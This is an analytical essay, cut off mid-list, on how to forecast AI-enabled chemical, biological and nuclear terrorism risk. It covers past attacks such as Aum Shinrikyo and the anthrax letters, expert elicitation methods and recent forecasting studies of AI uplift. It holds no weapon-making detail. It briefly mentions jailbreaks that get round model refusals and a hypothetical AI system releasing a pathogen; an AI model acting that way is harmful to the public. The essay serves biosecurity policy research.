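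The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, a response published within a week, objects that in more than 100 pages the commissioners justified this figure only by saying that they had talked to many experts. The word "unless" is also a problem, because if nothing happened, the commissioners could say that the world had acted. That defence looks weak, since they were still repeating the forecast more than a year later, presumably because they did not think the world had done enough.

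By the deadline, nobody had carried out the kind of attack the forecasters had in mind. In April 2013, a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. The letters hurt no one, but American law counts a weapon made with a toxin as a weapon of mass destruction. The forecast was so vague about the size of the attack that, read literally, it may have come true.

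### What a quiet decade shows

When ten years passed without a nuclear attack, only the four respondents who had called one certain were proved wrong. A respondent who put the chance of an attack at 20%, for example, had considered no attack the more likely outcome, at 80%.

The strength of the evidence depends on which forecasts we compare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an attack at 5% and another at 0.3%, and that the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others. The chance of ten quiet years is then:

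- 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the first expert is right;
- 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%, if the second is right.

Ten years without an attack are thus about 1.6 times as likely under the second expert's lower figure as under the first's. Someone who started out finding the two figures equally credible should now give the second a 62% chance of being right, and 72% after 20 years without an attack. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the second figure would take about 62 years without an attack.

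A decade without an attack is much stronger evidence against a high forecast of the yearly risk than against a low one. If the yearly risk were 30%, the chance of ten years without an attack would be under 3%. That chance would be 97.0% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 99.7% at 0.03%, so a quiet decade gives almost no help in choosing between low forecasts. We can therefore use the historical record to set a rough upper limit on the yearly risk, but not to work out how far below that limit the true figure lies.

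Booker and colleagues did a calculation of this kind with Lugar's results. They took the respondents' answers as a starting estimate and updated it to account for the absence of attacks, which lowered the ten-year nuclear risk from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, but as in the sums above, the estimate changes only modestly.

Their harsher verdict, that the experts had poor predictive ability, goes beyond the evidence. They count 0% as the correct answer, so a respondent who said 2% and saw nothing happen was wrong. They also apply the five-year answers to four successive five-year periods, although Lugar asked only about the first. Even on that test, a respondent who had answered 15% would have had a 52% chance of seeing all four periods pass quietly. (Two of their ten-year results look miscalculated as well. Their formula gives a 74% chance of no chemical attack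 and a 67% chance of no radiological attack, but they print 82% for both.)

A better case against the survey uses the average answers for all four kinds of attack. If the risks were independent, those averages implied only a 20% chance that none of the attacks would happen in ten years, so it is mildly surprising that none did. It would be less surprising if the four risks rise and fall together, as Lugar thought. All 85 respondents were forecasting the same decade, so their answers don't count as 85 separate tests.

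Counting the years without an attack also leaves out how many people tried to make a weapon. Ten such years would be good evidence of how hard weapons are to make if several capable groups had tried and failed, but if nobody had tried, they would be evidence about intent. The few known attempts therefore deserve more attention than the years between them.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

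Few would-be attackers will have better conditions for making weapons than Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, some of them scientists from good universities, and a fortune that outsiders later estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The police were also reluctant to investigate a registered religion.

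Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed completely. According to Leitenberg, the movement never had a strain that could cause the disease it wanted to spread, and its staff were not competent. The man in charge, who had a master's degree, told two senior colleagues, a metallurgist and a physician, that he had mastered a laboratory technique in two weeks. A postdoctoral researcher at another Japanese laboratory had failed at the same technique for six months and had to go to Paris for training. The two colleagues had no part in the biological work and probably could not tell whether the claim was true.

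Aum's chemists got further than its biologists. They made the nerve agent sarin, which the group used to kill seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and about a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more went to hospital. Asahara, the group's leader, had wanted to bring down the government and start a war between Japan and the United States. Forecasters would have expected far more deaths if they had judged the group by its money and scientists, but might have expected none if they had known about its blunders in biology. Because the same organisation, with the same leader and budget, failed with biological weapons but killed people with chemical ones, a result from biology can't simply be applied to chemistry.

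Later groups also had little success. Al Qaeda gave its biological work to a man with a bachelor's degree who had tested blood and urine samples in the army, and it paid a microbiologist to obtain equipment and a dangerous strain, without success. Leitenberg considers Islamic State the first non-state organisation to synthesise a chemical warfare agent since Aum, about 22 years earlier. Although the group controlled the large Iraqi city of Mosul at the time and had a substantial income, its product was poor, and he found no reports that the agent killed anyone.

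In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of scientists later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Leitenberg treats the case against a biodefence researcher as settled and complains that analysts who write about terrorists rarely include it.

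If the FBI was right about Ivins, the most effective biological attacker of recent decades had long practice and authorised access, but no movement or fortune behind him. A forecaster who listed terrorist groups and rated their abilities would have left him out, as would one who looked only at novices with AI models, because someone like Ivins would hardly have needed a model's advice. The case is also evidence against relying on long scientific training to filter out everyone who might do harm.

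### Is skill the main barrier?

Aum's failure is often cited in a dispute about tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have both interviewed scientists from past weapons programmes, argue that equipment, materials and written instructions are the easier part of making a biological weapon. They think it is harder to assemble people with the right practical skills, keep them together for years and let them learn from one another. The Soviet programme needed years to move production to a new plant, even though it had the documents and could send experienced staff.

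Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel give organisation as much weight as manual skill. A secret group has to limit what its members tell each other, which makes errors harder to find. Its leader may promote loyal members over more capable ones, and frightened subordinates may report successes that did not happen. Aum had all of these problems. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, forecasters who judge a group by counting its scientists and fermenters will regularly overestimate what it can do.

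Their critics reply that the barrier can fall over time. Work that once required a skilled hand may later be sold as a kit with instructions, or done by a company for a fee. Scientists also publish their methods in more detail than they used to, often with video. Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that even basic laboratory skills are much of a barrier.

Both sides can cite the same experiments. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built a virus from its published genetic sequence. Leitenberg's table of such studies names three scientists, but he estimates the number who took part at around 20, with a question mark, and the earlier work behind it at about 20 years. In 2003 another American team assembled a smaller virus, harmless to humans, in about two weeks. For the critics, this shows how fast a difficult task becomes routine. Vogel's side can answer that the second team included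 a Nobel laureate and some of the best molecular biologists in the country. An expert team's speed is evidence that the procedure has improved, but not of how long a beginner would need.

The Aum case is less clear evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument than its frequent citation suggests. Aum worked with a harmless strain because it lacked knowledge and judgement, not manual skill, and a competent adviser could have pointed out the mistake. So some of what looks like a lack of skill may be a lack of advice. Rodriguez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about some of the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. But Asahara's organisation responded badly to unwelcome news, so it might have ignored such advice.

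The anthrax letters also complicate the matter. If Ivins acted alone, the attack itself did not require a team, but he had spent his career in an institution where colleagues, training and routine supplied the experience that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel describe. Skill and organisation probably explain much of the past failure. But no group in the record had current tools or a current AI model, so the record does not show how much of this barrier remains once tools and advice improve.

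### What pushes forecasts up or down

Writers on CBRN terrorism fall roughly into three groups. Pessimists expect a catastrophic attack sooner or later, optimists consider one very unlikely, and pragmatists expect smaller attacks with cruder weapons. They mostly argue from the same few cases. Pessimists take Aum Shinrikyo as proof that some groups want mass murder and can recruit scientists for it, while optimists point out that the group was rich and still failed to make working biological weapons. Because the evidence is so thin, forecasters' habits of judgement can have a large effect on their forecasts.

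People judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Lugar sent out his questionnaire about three years after the anthrax letters, when every respondent could recall them. Leitenberg writes that analysts of that period worked in an atmosphere of apprehension that "essentially fed on itself". Fiction can also make an event seem more likely. In the late 1990s President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack on New York, and was worried enough to ask officials and scientists how realistic it was.

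Describing an attack in detail makes people overestimate its probability even more. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often rate a specific story as more probable than a general event that includes it. For example, a scenario in which a named group steals a named material and attacks a named city feels more likely than "a terrorist attack with an unusual weapon", although it is one case of such an attack and so cannot be more likely.

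Experts may also be inclined to give high estimates. Baxter and colleagues quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that a higher estimate of the risk makes weapons experts more prominent and better funded. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Booker and colleagues cite, suspects that people who already worry about such threats are the most likely to become security experts. Lugar's sample gives this some support, since none of the respondents thought that their country spent too much on preventing proliferation and 79% thought it spent too little. But people who have studied a danger closely may worry about it for good reasons, so their shared opinion does not prove that their probabilities were too high.

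Lugar's charts also show a more technical source of inflation. When asked about a dirty bomb within ten years, 21% of respondents chose a figure from 50% to 59%, compared with 6% in the band below and 1% in the band above. Booker and colleagues suspect that many of them simply wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and when most other answers are low, this raises the average. It affects the median less, which is one reason to prefer the median here.

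Other habits make forecasts too low. People find it hard to imagine an event without precedent, and easily assume that what has never happened can't happen. Before October 2001 very few studies had considered anthrax in the post, so the authorities were badly prepared for it. Forecasters may also examine one route to an attack and find it implausible, without considering others. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen, and to overestimate the chance that a long series of steps will all succeed. Forecasts of terrorist attacks are prone to both errors, since each plot needs many steps but there may be many plotters.

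Naming a bias is much easier than measuring its effect on a forecast. An optimist can accuse a pessimist of being swayed by vivid stories, and the pessimist can answer that the optimist lacks imagination, but we can't tell from either accusation whether a forecast of 20% should have been 2% or 25%.

### Models of events that have not happened

In 2009 the US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks, including those with weapons of mass destruction. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) reports that no one had documented a credible method for doing so. The group writes that it is "simply not possible" to validate a predictive model of events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

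The group gives two reasons. The first is that there are few or no past cases for estimating the model's parameters or checking its output. The second is that the model has to describe people, who, unlike hurricanes, change their plans when they learn how others mean to stop them. So even a model that fits past attacks well may fail once governments act on it.

Scientists in other fields estimate the risk of large, rare events from small, common ones. Seismologists, for instance, know how the frequency of earthquakes falls as their size increases, and can extend the curve to sizes they have seldom observed. JASON regards such methods as a useful example. But they work best when large and small events have the same causes, which is doubtful for CBRN terrorism. Data on a thousand attempted poisonings with household chemicals would be little help in estimating the chance that someone releases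 a contagious pathogen.

JASON's verdict needs qualifying, because the record can discredit some models even if it can't confirm any. As the sums above show, the years without a nuclear attack already count heavily against a model that gave a 30% yearly chance of one. But most current disputes concern much lower probabilities, where decades without an attack would leave rival models almost equally plausible.

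Some people had urged the government to relax scientific standards because the threat was so urgent. JASON thought this was misguided and recommended that researchers build testable models of smaller, well-defined parts of the problem. This advice is sensible for AI uplift, since trials with novices can test at least one part of the forecast.

### Were the official scenarios exaggerated?

Officials can't wait for a validated model before they prepare for an attack, so many have worked from scenarios. Leitenberg, who had criticised such scenarios since the early 2000s, reviewed in 2018 the exercises that government agencies and private organisations ran between 1998 and 2005. Officials in these exercises practised responding to imaginary releases of deadly diseases. He calls the exercises "very highly exaggerated to hysterical", and says the same of 2003 planning scenarios in which terrorists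 attacked several cities one after another.

His most specific complaint is about risk assessments that the US government ordered. The modellers ran millions of simulations of how an agent would spread in different weather and other conditions. But he says they assumed in every run that the attackers already had a high-quality product, and never discussed who could make or obtain it, or who could release it over a city as the model required. If so, the simulations gave precise estimates of an attack's consequences but no information about its probability, and readers could easily confuse the two.

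Events since then have mostly supported Leitenberg's view. He recalls two American officials telling him privately, about ten years before he wrote, that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. The officials offered no evidence, and no such groups had emerged by 2018.

Defenders of the scenarios can reply that an exercise, like a hospital fire drill, prepares people for an event without predicting it, and that planners learn more from a severe case than from a mild one. They can also argue that the rarity of past attacks does not limit how bad the next one might be. Few terrorist attacks before September 2001 had killed more than a few hundred people, but the attack that month killed almost 3,000. A contagious disease could kill far more, as natural pandemics have.

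Suppose, for example, that an attack that would kill a million people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. On average it would kill 1,000 people a year, many more than all known CBRN attacks by terrorists combined have killed. Yet the chance of seeing no such attack in 25 years is 97.5%, so someone who judged the danger by the years since Aum would almost certainly miss it.

But this reply would work for any figures, even invented ones. If the true probability is 0.001%, the average falls to ten lives a year, and 25 years without such an attack aren't enough to show which figure is right. The estimate then depends on whether anyone could actually make and release the weapon, a question the modellers skipped, according to Leitenberg.

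## Asking experts for usable forecasts

The Lugar survey was hard to interpret because its wording was vague and answers of 50% may have meant "no idea". Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts, can prevent many such problems. The organisers write questions whose answers can be checked against events, and choose a panel. They collect each member's estimate in private, let members share their reasons and revise their estimates, and then combine the results.

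*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a biology panel has to reason about attacks that never happened. This makes it more important to train members in calibration and record disagreements properly than in computer security, where a panel can start from decades of recorded incidents.

### Writing a question that can be settled

Take the question "Will AI soon let amateurs make biological weapons?" One forecaster might say 5% and another 90% without disagreeing about anything, because the first imagines a schoolchild next year and the second a biology graduate in 2035. A usable version has to specify the actor, the baseline, the task, the criterion for success, the date and the judge. For example:

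> Suppose that, by 31 December 2028, researchers report a trial in which they randomly assigned at least 400 science graduates, with no laboratory experience beyond their degree courses, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the best AI models on general sale, with the usual safeguards. What percentage of each group completed all three core tasks of Active Site's trial within eight weeks, as judged by three virologists who did not know which group produced which sample? If nobody reports such a trial by that date, the question is void.

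The laboratory work is a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one because it needs similar skills. Experts forecast both groups' success rates, so their answers include the baseline. The question also mentions safeguards because Active Site removed them from some of its models. Removing them suits a study of what models can do, but a member of the public would have got less help.

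The rewritten question no longer mentions weapons, so the organisers need a second question to connect the trial with the harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, assuming various results from a repeat of Active Site's trial. The median forecast was 0.7% if 5% of the internet group and 25% of the group with models completed the core tasks, roughly double the 0.3% forecast if there was no such gain. At a success rate of 50%, it was 1.3%.

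Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, defines a capability threshold in a similar way. An AI system crosses it if a randomised trial finds that the system enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise influenza virus, and if an expert panel judges that it helps to create "satisfactory" attack plans. The first condition is precise, but nobody should actually run that trial, so evaluators would need a proxy. The second depends on what the panel considers satisfactory, and unless its members agree on a marking scheme beforehand, they could disagree about whether the same plan meets the condition.

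Precise wording can also exclude an event that most readers would have counted. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute was right to apply its rule, since organisers who change the criteria afterwards can make any forecast look good. Organisers would do better to test the wording on a few imagined events before the survey starts.

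Sometimes the cause of an event will stay in dispute. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, faced this problem with outbreaks that might have begun in a laboratory. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that a panel estimates the probability that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and an outbreak with a 30% chance counts as 0.3 of an event. The organisers can then settle the question, but forecasters must predict the panel's opinion as well as the outbreak.

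Very broad questions produce numbers that are easy to misread. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that 272 researchers saw a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who included cyberattacks in the same category. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so the 12% can't serve as a forecast for CBRN weapons. Saeri and colleagues wanted to rank 24 kinds of AI risk, and broad categories are more useful for that. They caution that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

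Organisers can ask only a few of the many possible questions, and interviews help to find candidates. The American non-profit NTI, for example, consulted 21 experts for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which predicts what AI will be able to do in biology over the next three years. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more formal method, in which experts build a simplified network of questions whose answers would help predict the outcome that matters. A good question has an answer that is still uncertain and would change the final estimate. If a forecaster would put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% whatever next year's test scores were, forecasting those scores doesn't help estimate the risk.

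### Choosing the panel

Domain experts know where a project is likely to fail, which a clever outsider may not. But a virologist may know nothing about terrorists, and an intelligence analyst may never have worked in a laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore recommends a panel that includes biosecurity experts to judge how much practical help test scores imply, biological weapons experts to judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence. Experience of real adversaries is also useful. For its survey *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology sought out practitioners in intelligence, military planning and CBRN risks, among other fields.

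Few people know both AI and weapons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explores using language models as extra estimators, after checking their answers against those of human experts. This might help with routine parameters. However, repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions, and a model that estimates the danger of similar models may share their blind spots.

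Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Their advantage is practice at turning mixed evidence into probabilities and then learning how accurate they were, which few virologists get. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research that found their accuracy persisted over several years of geopolitical forecasting. But Williams warns that this record consists largely of short-run questions. It is better evidence for their forecasts of next year's trial than for those of an epidemic that may never happen.

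Where organisers recruit experts can matter as much as the type of expertise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, along with framing and anchoring, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament were graduate students. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, and they told a reader of Williams's article that their experts were probably more worried than the people at an ordinary health security conference. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, so the experts' median estimate was one person's answer, the fourth-highest.

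Organisers who recruit both experts and superforecasters can check whether the choice of panel matters. They should report each group separately before pooling the answers. In the final survey of 2022, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% probability to human extinction from an engineered pathogen, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. Because there were seven experts and 73 superforecasters, a pooled median would have been close to the superforecasters' figure. Superforecasters also came closer than virologists to the result of Active Site's trial, but that doesn't establish which group forecasts attacks more accurately.

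### Private estimates and shared reasons

Each panel member should write down an estimate alone before any discussion, because people's estimates tend to move towards the first number mentioned, and junior members may defer to senior ones. Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review his risk estimates and give their own. Their medians mostly matched his, but they were reviewing his report, so his figures may have anchored theirs.

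On a scale from 0% to 100%, respondents cannot see the difference between annual probabilities of 0.01% and 0.1%, although the first means one event in 10,000 years on average and the second means one in 1,000. A form with options such as "1 in 100", "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000" makes them choose between these orders of magnitude.

The best-known procedure for the later rounds is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. One of its first uses was to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers send back a summary of the answers and reasons, the members revise their answers, and the process repeats. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds. They argue that anonymity reduces conformity and the influence of status,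 and that repetition removes disagreements that arose only because people understood a definition differently.

Murray and colleagues use a modified version called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It usually works as follows:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, so that the best guess does not anchor the range.
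2. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names.
3. The experts discuss why the answers differ, what the question means and what evidence they have missed.
4. Each expert gives a second estimate in private.
5. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

In a classic Delphi, the experts never talk to each other directly, and the organisers often hope for consensus. IDEA has the experts talk live without requiring them to agree. This exposes misunderstandings faster, but a confident speaker can still sway the group before the second estimate.

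A group's answers usually move closer together in later rounds. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again three months later, after telling them the trial's result and each other's forecasts, and the range of their risk estimates was much narrower. Some of the narrowing may have come from the new evidence and some from a wish not to stand out. Organisers who want to separate these effects should reveal the evidence first and the other forecasts later.

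Sharing reasons is useful because two forecasters may give the same number for incompatible reasons. In the 2022 tournament, one team found that its members disagreed both about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and about how likely anyone would be to use it successfully. Evidence about AI models bears mainly on the first disagreement.

A panel member who explains in detail why an attack with a weapon would succeed could help someone plan one. The tournament's organisers therefore kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main discussion and asked for numbers without reasons. This was sensible, but the panel lost the chance to correct its mistakes on the questions with the highest stakes. A possible compromise is to let members discuss motives, numbers of attempts and past cases, and to leave technical details to a small vetted group.

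### Weighting experts by test questions

Most organisers give every expert's answer the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures: a low one, with a 5% chance that the true value is below it; a middle one, with equal chances that the true value is above or below it; and a high one, with a 5% chance that the true value is above it.

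If there are 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. If eight of the 20 fall outside an expert's ranges, the ranges are too narrow. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true values by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.

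An expert's weight depends mostly on calibration. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.005 and 2, multiplying each expert's scores gives weights of 0.5 and 0.01. The first expert therefore gets 98% of the total weight, even though the second gave much narrower ranges.

The method needs test questions that resemble the question being forecast. Organisers can ask about the scores of new models or the success rates of novices in a trial, but they can't ask about biological attacks that killed 100,000 people, because there are no recent ones. Someone who is good at predicting how students handle laboratory equipment may be no better than others at predicting what attackers will do.

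In a similar but simpler approach, Parry and colleagues ranked their 77 forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions with known answers and looked separately at the best fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median forecast for the 2028 outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. The middle half of the group's forecasts still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so most of the disagreement remained among the most accurate forecasters.

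### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 2% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, 0.2%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or about 2.5%.

To get the geometric mean of odds, we first turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. We then multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives about 0.0034. Finally, we divide that by one plus itself to turn it back into a probability, 0.34%.

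The table shows what happens when one expert changes an answer.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 2%, 10% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.34% |
| Highest answer rises to 30% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 0.44% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.14% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, and the median doesn't respond to either change. The geometric mean of odds responds to both, including a difference between two tiny probabilities that the expert may not have thought about carefully. It also breaks down at the extremes, and is undefined when the forecasts include both 0% and 100%, as did those Lugar received on nuclear attack.

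The choice between mean and median can matter more than anything the experts learn in discussion. If the attack would kill a million people, the mean implies about 25,000 expected deaths a year and the median 2,000. Someone who cares about expected deaths and considers each of the five experts equally likely to be right should use the mean. But if the 10% estimate came from an expert who misunderstood the question, most of those 25,000 expected deaths come from that mistake. The median is less affected by careless answers, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are.

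Real panels are at least as divided. Of Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters, a quarter put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. A single answer of 50% would have raised the mean by 0.65 percentage points, or twice the median forecast. Organisers should therefore publish the individual answers without names and calculate the result in more than one way. If the decision depends on which method they use, they need to ask the experts with the lowest and highest forecasts why they differ.

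### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It was the main source of expert numbers on biological catastrophe before current language models. In the final survey, the median biorisk expert put the risk of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.8%. For natural pathogens, the two groups nearly agreed, at 0.85% and 1%.

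Some of the experts' answers were hard to reconcile. Their median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25%. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological weapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other groups. Williams suggests that the forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific routes to harm, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger after 2050. Organisers can catch such mismatches during the survey by showing forecasters their answers side by side and asking them to explain or revise what they wrote.

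Williams also regrets that the organisers asked for overall probabilities, which required each forecaster to guess what governments would do. She proposes asking forecasters to estimate the risk under different policies instead.

### The 2025 study

The Forecasting Research Institute took that approach in its next large study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, 11 only in biosecurity, and 8 only in laboratory work. Another 22 participants were superforecasters.

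The participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave the same probability on the assumption that AI had reached one of 13 abilities by early 2026. The median expert's answers included:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
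| The same, with two kinds of safeguard in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

"Human-caused" can include accidents. The later survey by Parry and colleagues explicitly included laboratory accidents in the term, so neither 0.3% nor 1.5% should be quoted as the probability of a terrorist attack.

A high test score raised the estimate slightly more than the influenza scenario, in which half of all non-experts can make a dangerous virus. This is odd, because the score is only indirect evidence that a model helps, while the scenario assumes that the help has worked. Perhaps the experts thought a model with that score would also help skilled people or help with worse pathogens. Or the difference may be noise, since medians from 46 people can easily move by a quarter of a percentage point. Either way,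 the figures are too rough to rank the two abilities by danger.

One safeguard was a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders. The other was protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. With both in place, the median fell by 0.85 percentage points, almost 90% of the increase from the influenza scenario. But the scenario with these safeguards also required the most advanced models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings omits this condition, and a government that adopted only the screening and the jailbreak protection should not expect the full reduction.

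### Conditional forecasts and causes

The experts estimated the risk of an epidemic in a world where AI had reached the virologists' score by early 2026. Other things in that world, from protein-design tools to government defences, would probably differ too, so the fivefold difference between the first two rows of the table doesn't measure how much a model with that score would raise the risk by itself.

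An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that technology advances fast and a 60% chance that it advances slowly. The yearly risk of an epidemic is 1% in the fast world and 0.2% in the slow one, entirely because of laboratory equipment. A language model reaches the high score with 90% probability in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, but nobody ever uses it to do harm. The risk given a high score is then:

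(0.4 × 0.9 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2%) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89%

Without a high score, the same calculation gives about 0.26%. The forecast given a high score is about three and a half times as large, even though the model has no effect, because a high score is evidence of being in the fast world.

To get closer to a causal estimate, the organisers can ask about a decision that doesn't depend on the state of the world. One such question is "A developer has built a model with this score and tosses a coin to decide whether to release it on 1 January 2028. How likely is the epidemic that year if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails?" Everything else is the same on average in both cases, so the difference between the two answers is the expert's estimate of the release's effect. But nobody will toss the coin, so nobody can score the answers, whereas an ordinary conditional forecast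 can be scored if its condition comes true.

The safeguard figures need the same caution. A country might require screening because it has just survived an attempted attack. Its risk would then be high for other reasons, and the forecast would understate the benefit of screening. If well-governed countries are more likely to require screening, the forecast would overstate the benefit.

A conditional forecast can also become outdated once its condition is met. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists, years before most of the panel expected. The panel's estimate for 2028 under that condition was 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025, the median was again 0.3%, even though their definition was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. This was a different panel, and some members may not have known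 about o3's result. Others may have decided, once a model had passed the test and nothing terrible had happened, that the test mattered less than they had thought. The 1.5% was what one panel expected to believe if the condition was met, so a developer who wants experts' current view has to ask them again.

The baseline shows how surprised the panel would have been by the high score. Someone who gave both median answers, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI reached the score, could consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of reaching it. With any higher chance, the risk from high-score cases alone would exceed 0.3%. Organisers can run this check on each person's answers during the survey.

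The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 compares scenarios in the same way. The median expert puts the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. The institute rightly says this comparison can only "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds. The question covers AI-related catastrophes of every kind, so it gives no separate figure for weapons.

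Organisers would have to ask chemists and nuclear engineers similar questions about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because the virologists' estimates don't apply to those weapons.

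## Calculating risk from its parts

Analysts can calculate a risk by splitting it into factors, estimating each factor separately and multiplying the estimates. Engineers developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear reactors. It can also show why experts disagree. If one expert puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 3%, their estimates for each factor can show whether they disagree about laboratory work, terrorists or how diseases spread.

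Righetti used it to estimate how crossing his capability threshold would change the risk of an epidemic. His model covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts only attacks with a contagious virus that kill more than 10,000 people. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many members, and the anthrax letters, which could not start an epidemic. Because the model leaves out states, larger groups and attacks with non-contagious agents, he suggests treating its results as a lower bound for the total biological risk from AI.

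### Six factors

The model multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with enough money to try, in three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("graduates" below), and others;
2. the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no police to fear;
3. the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, without being stopped;
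4. the share who would try in a given year;
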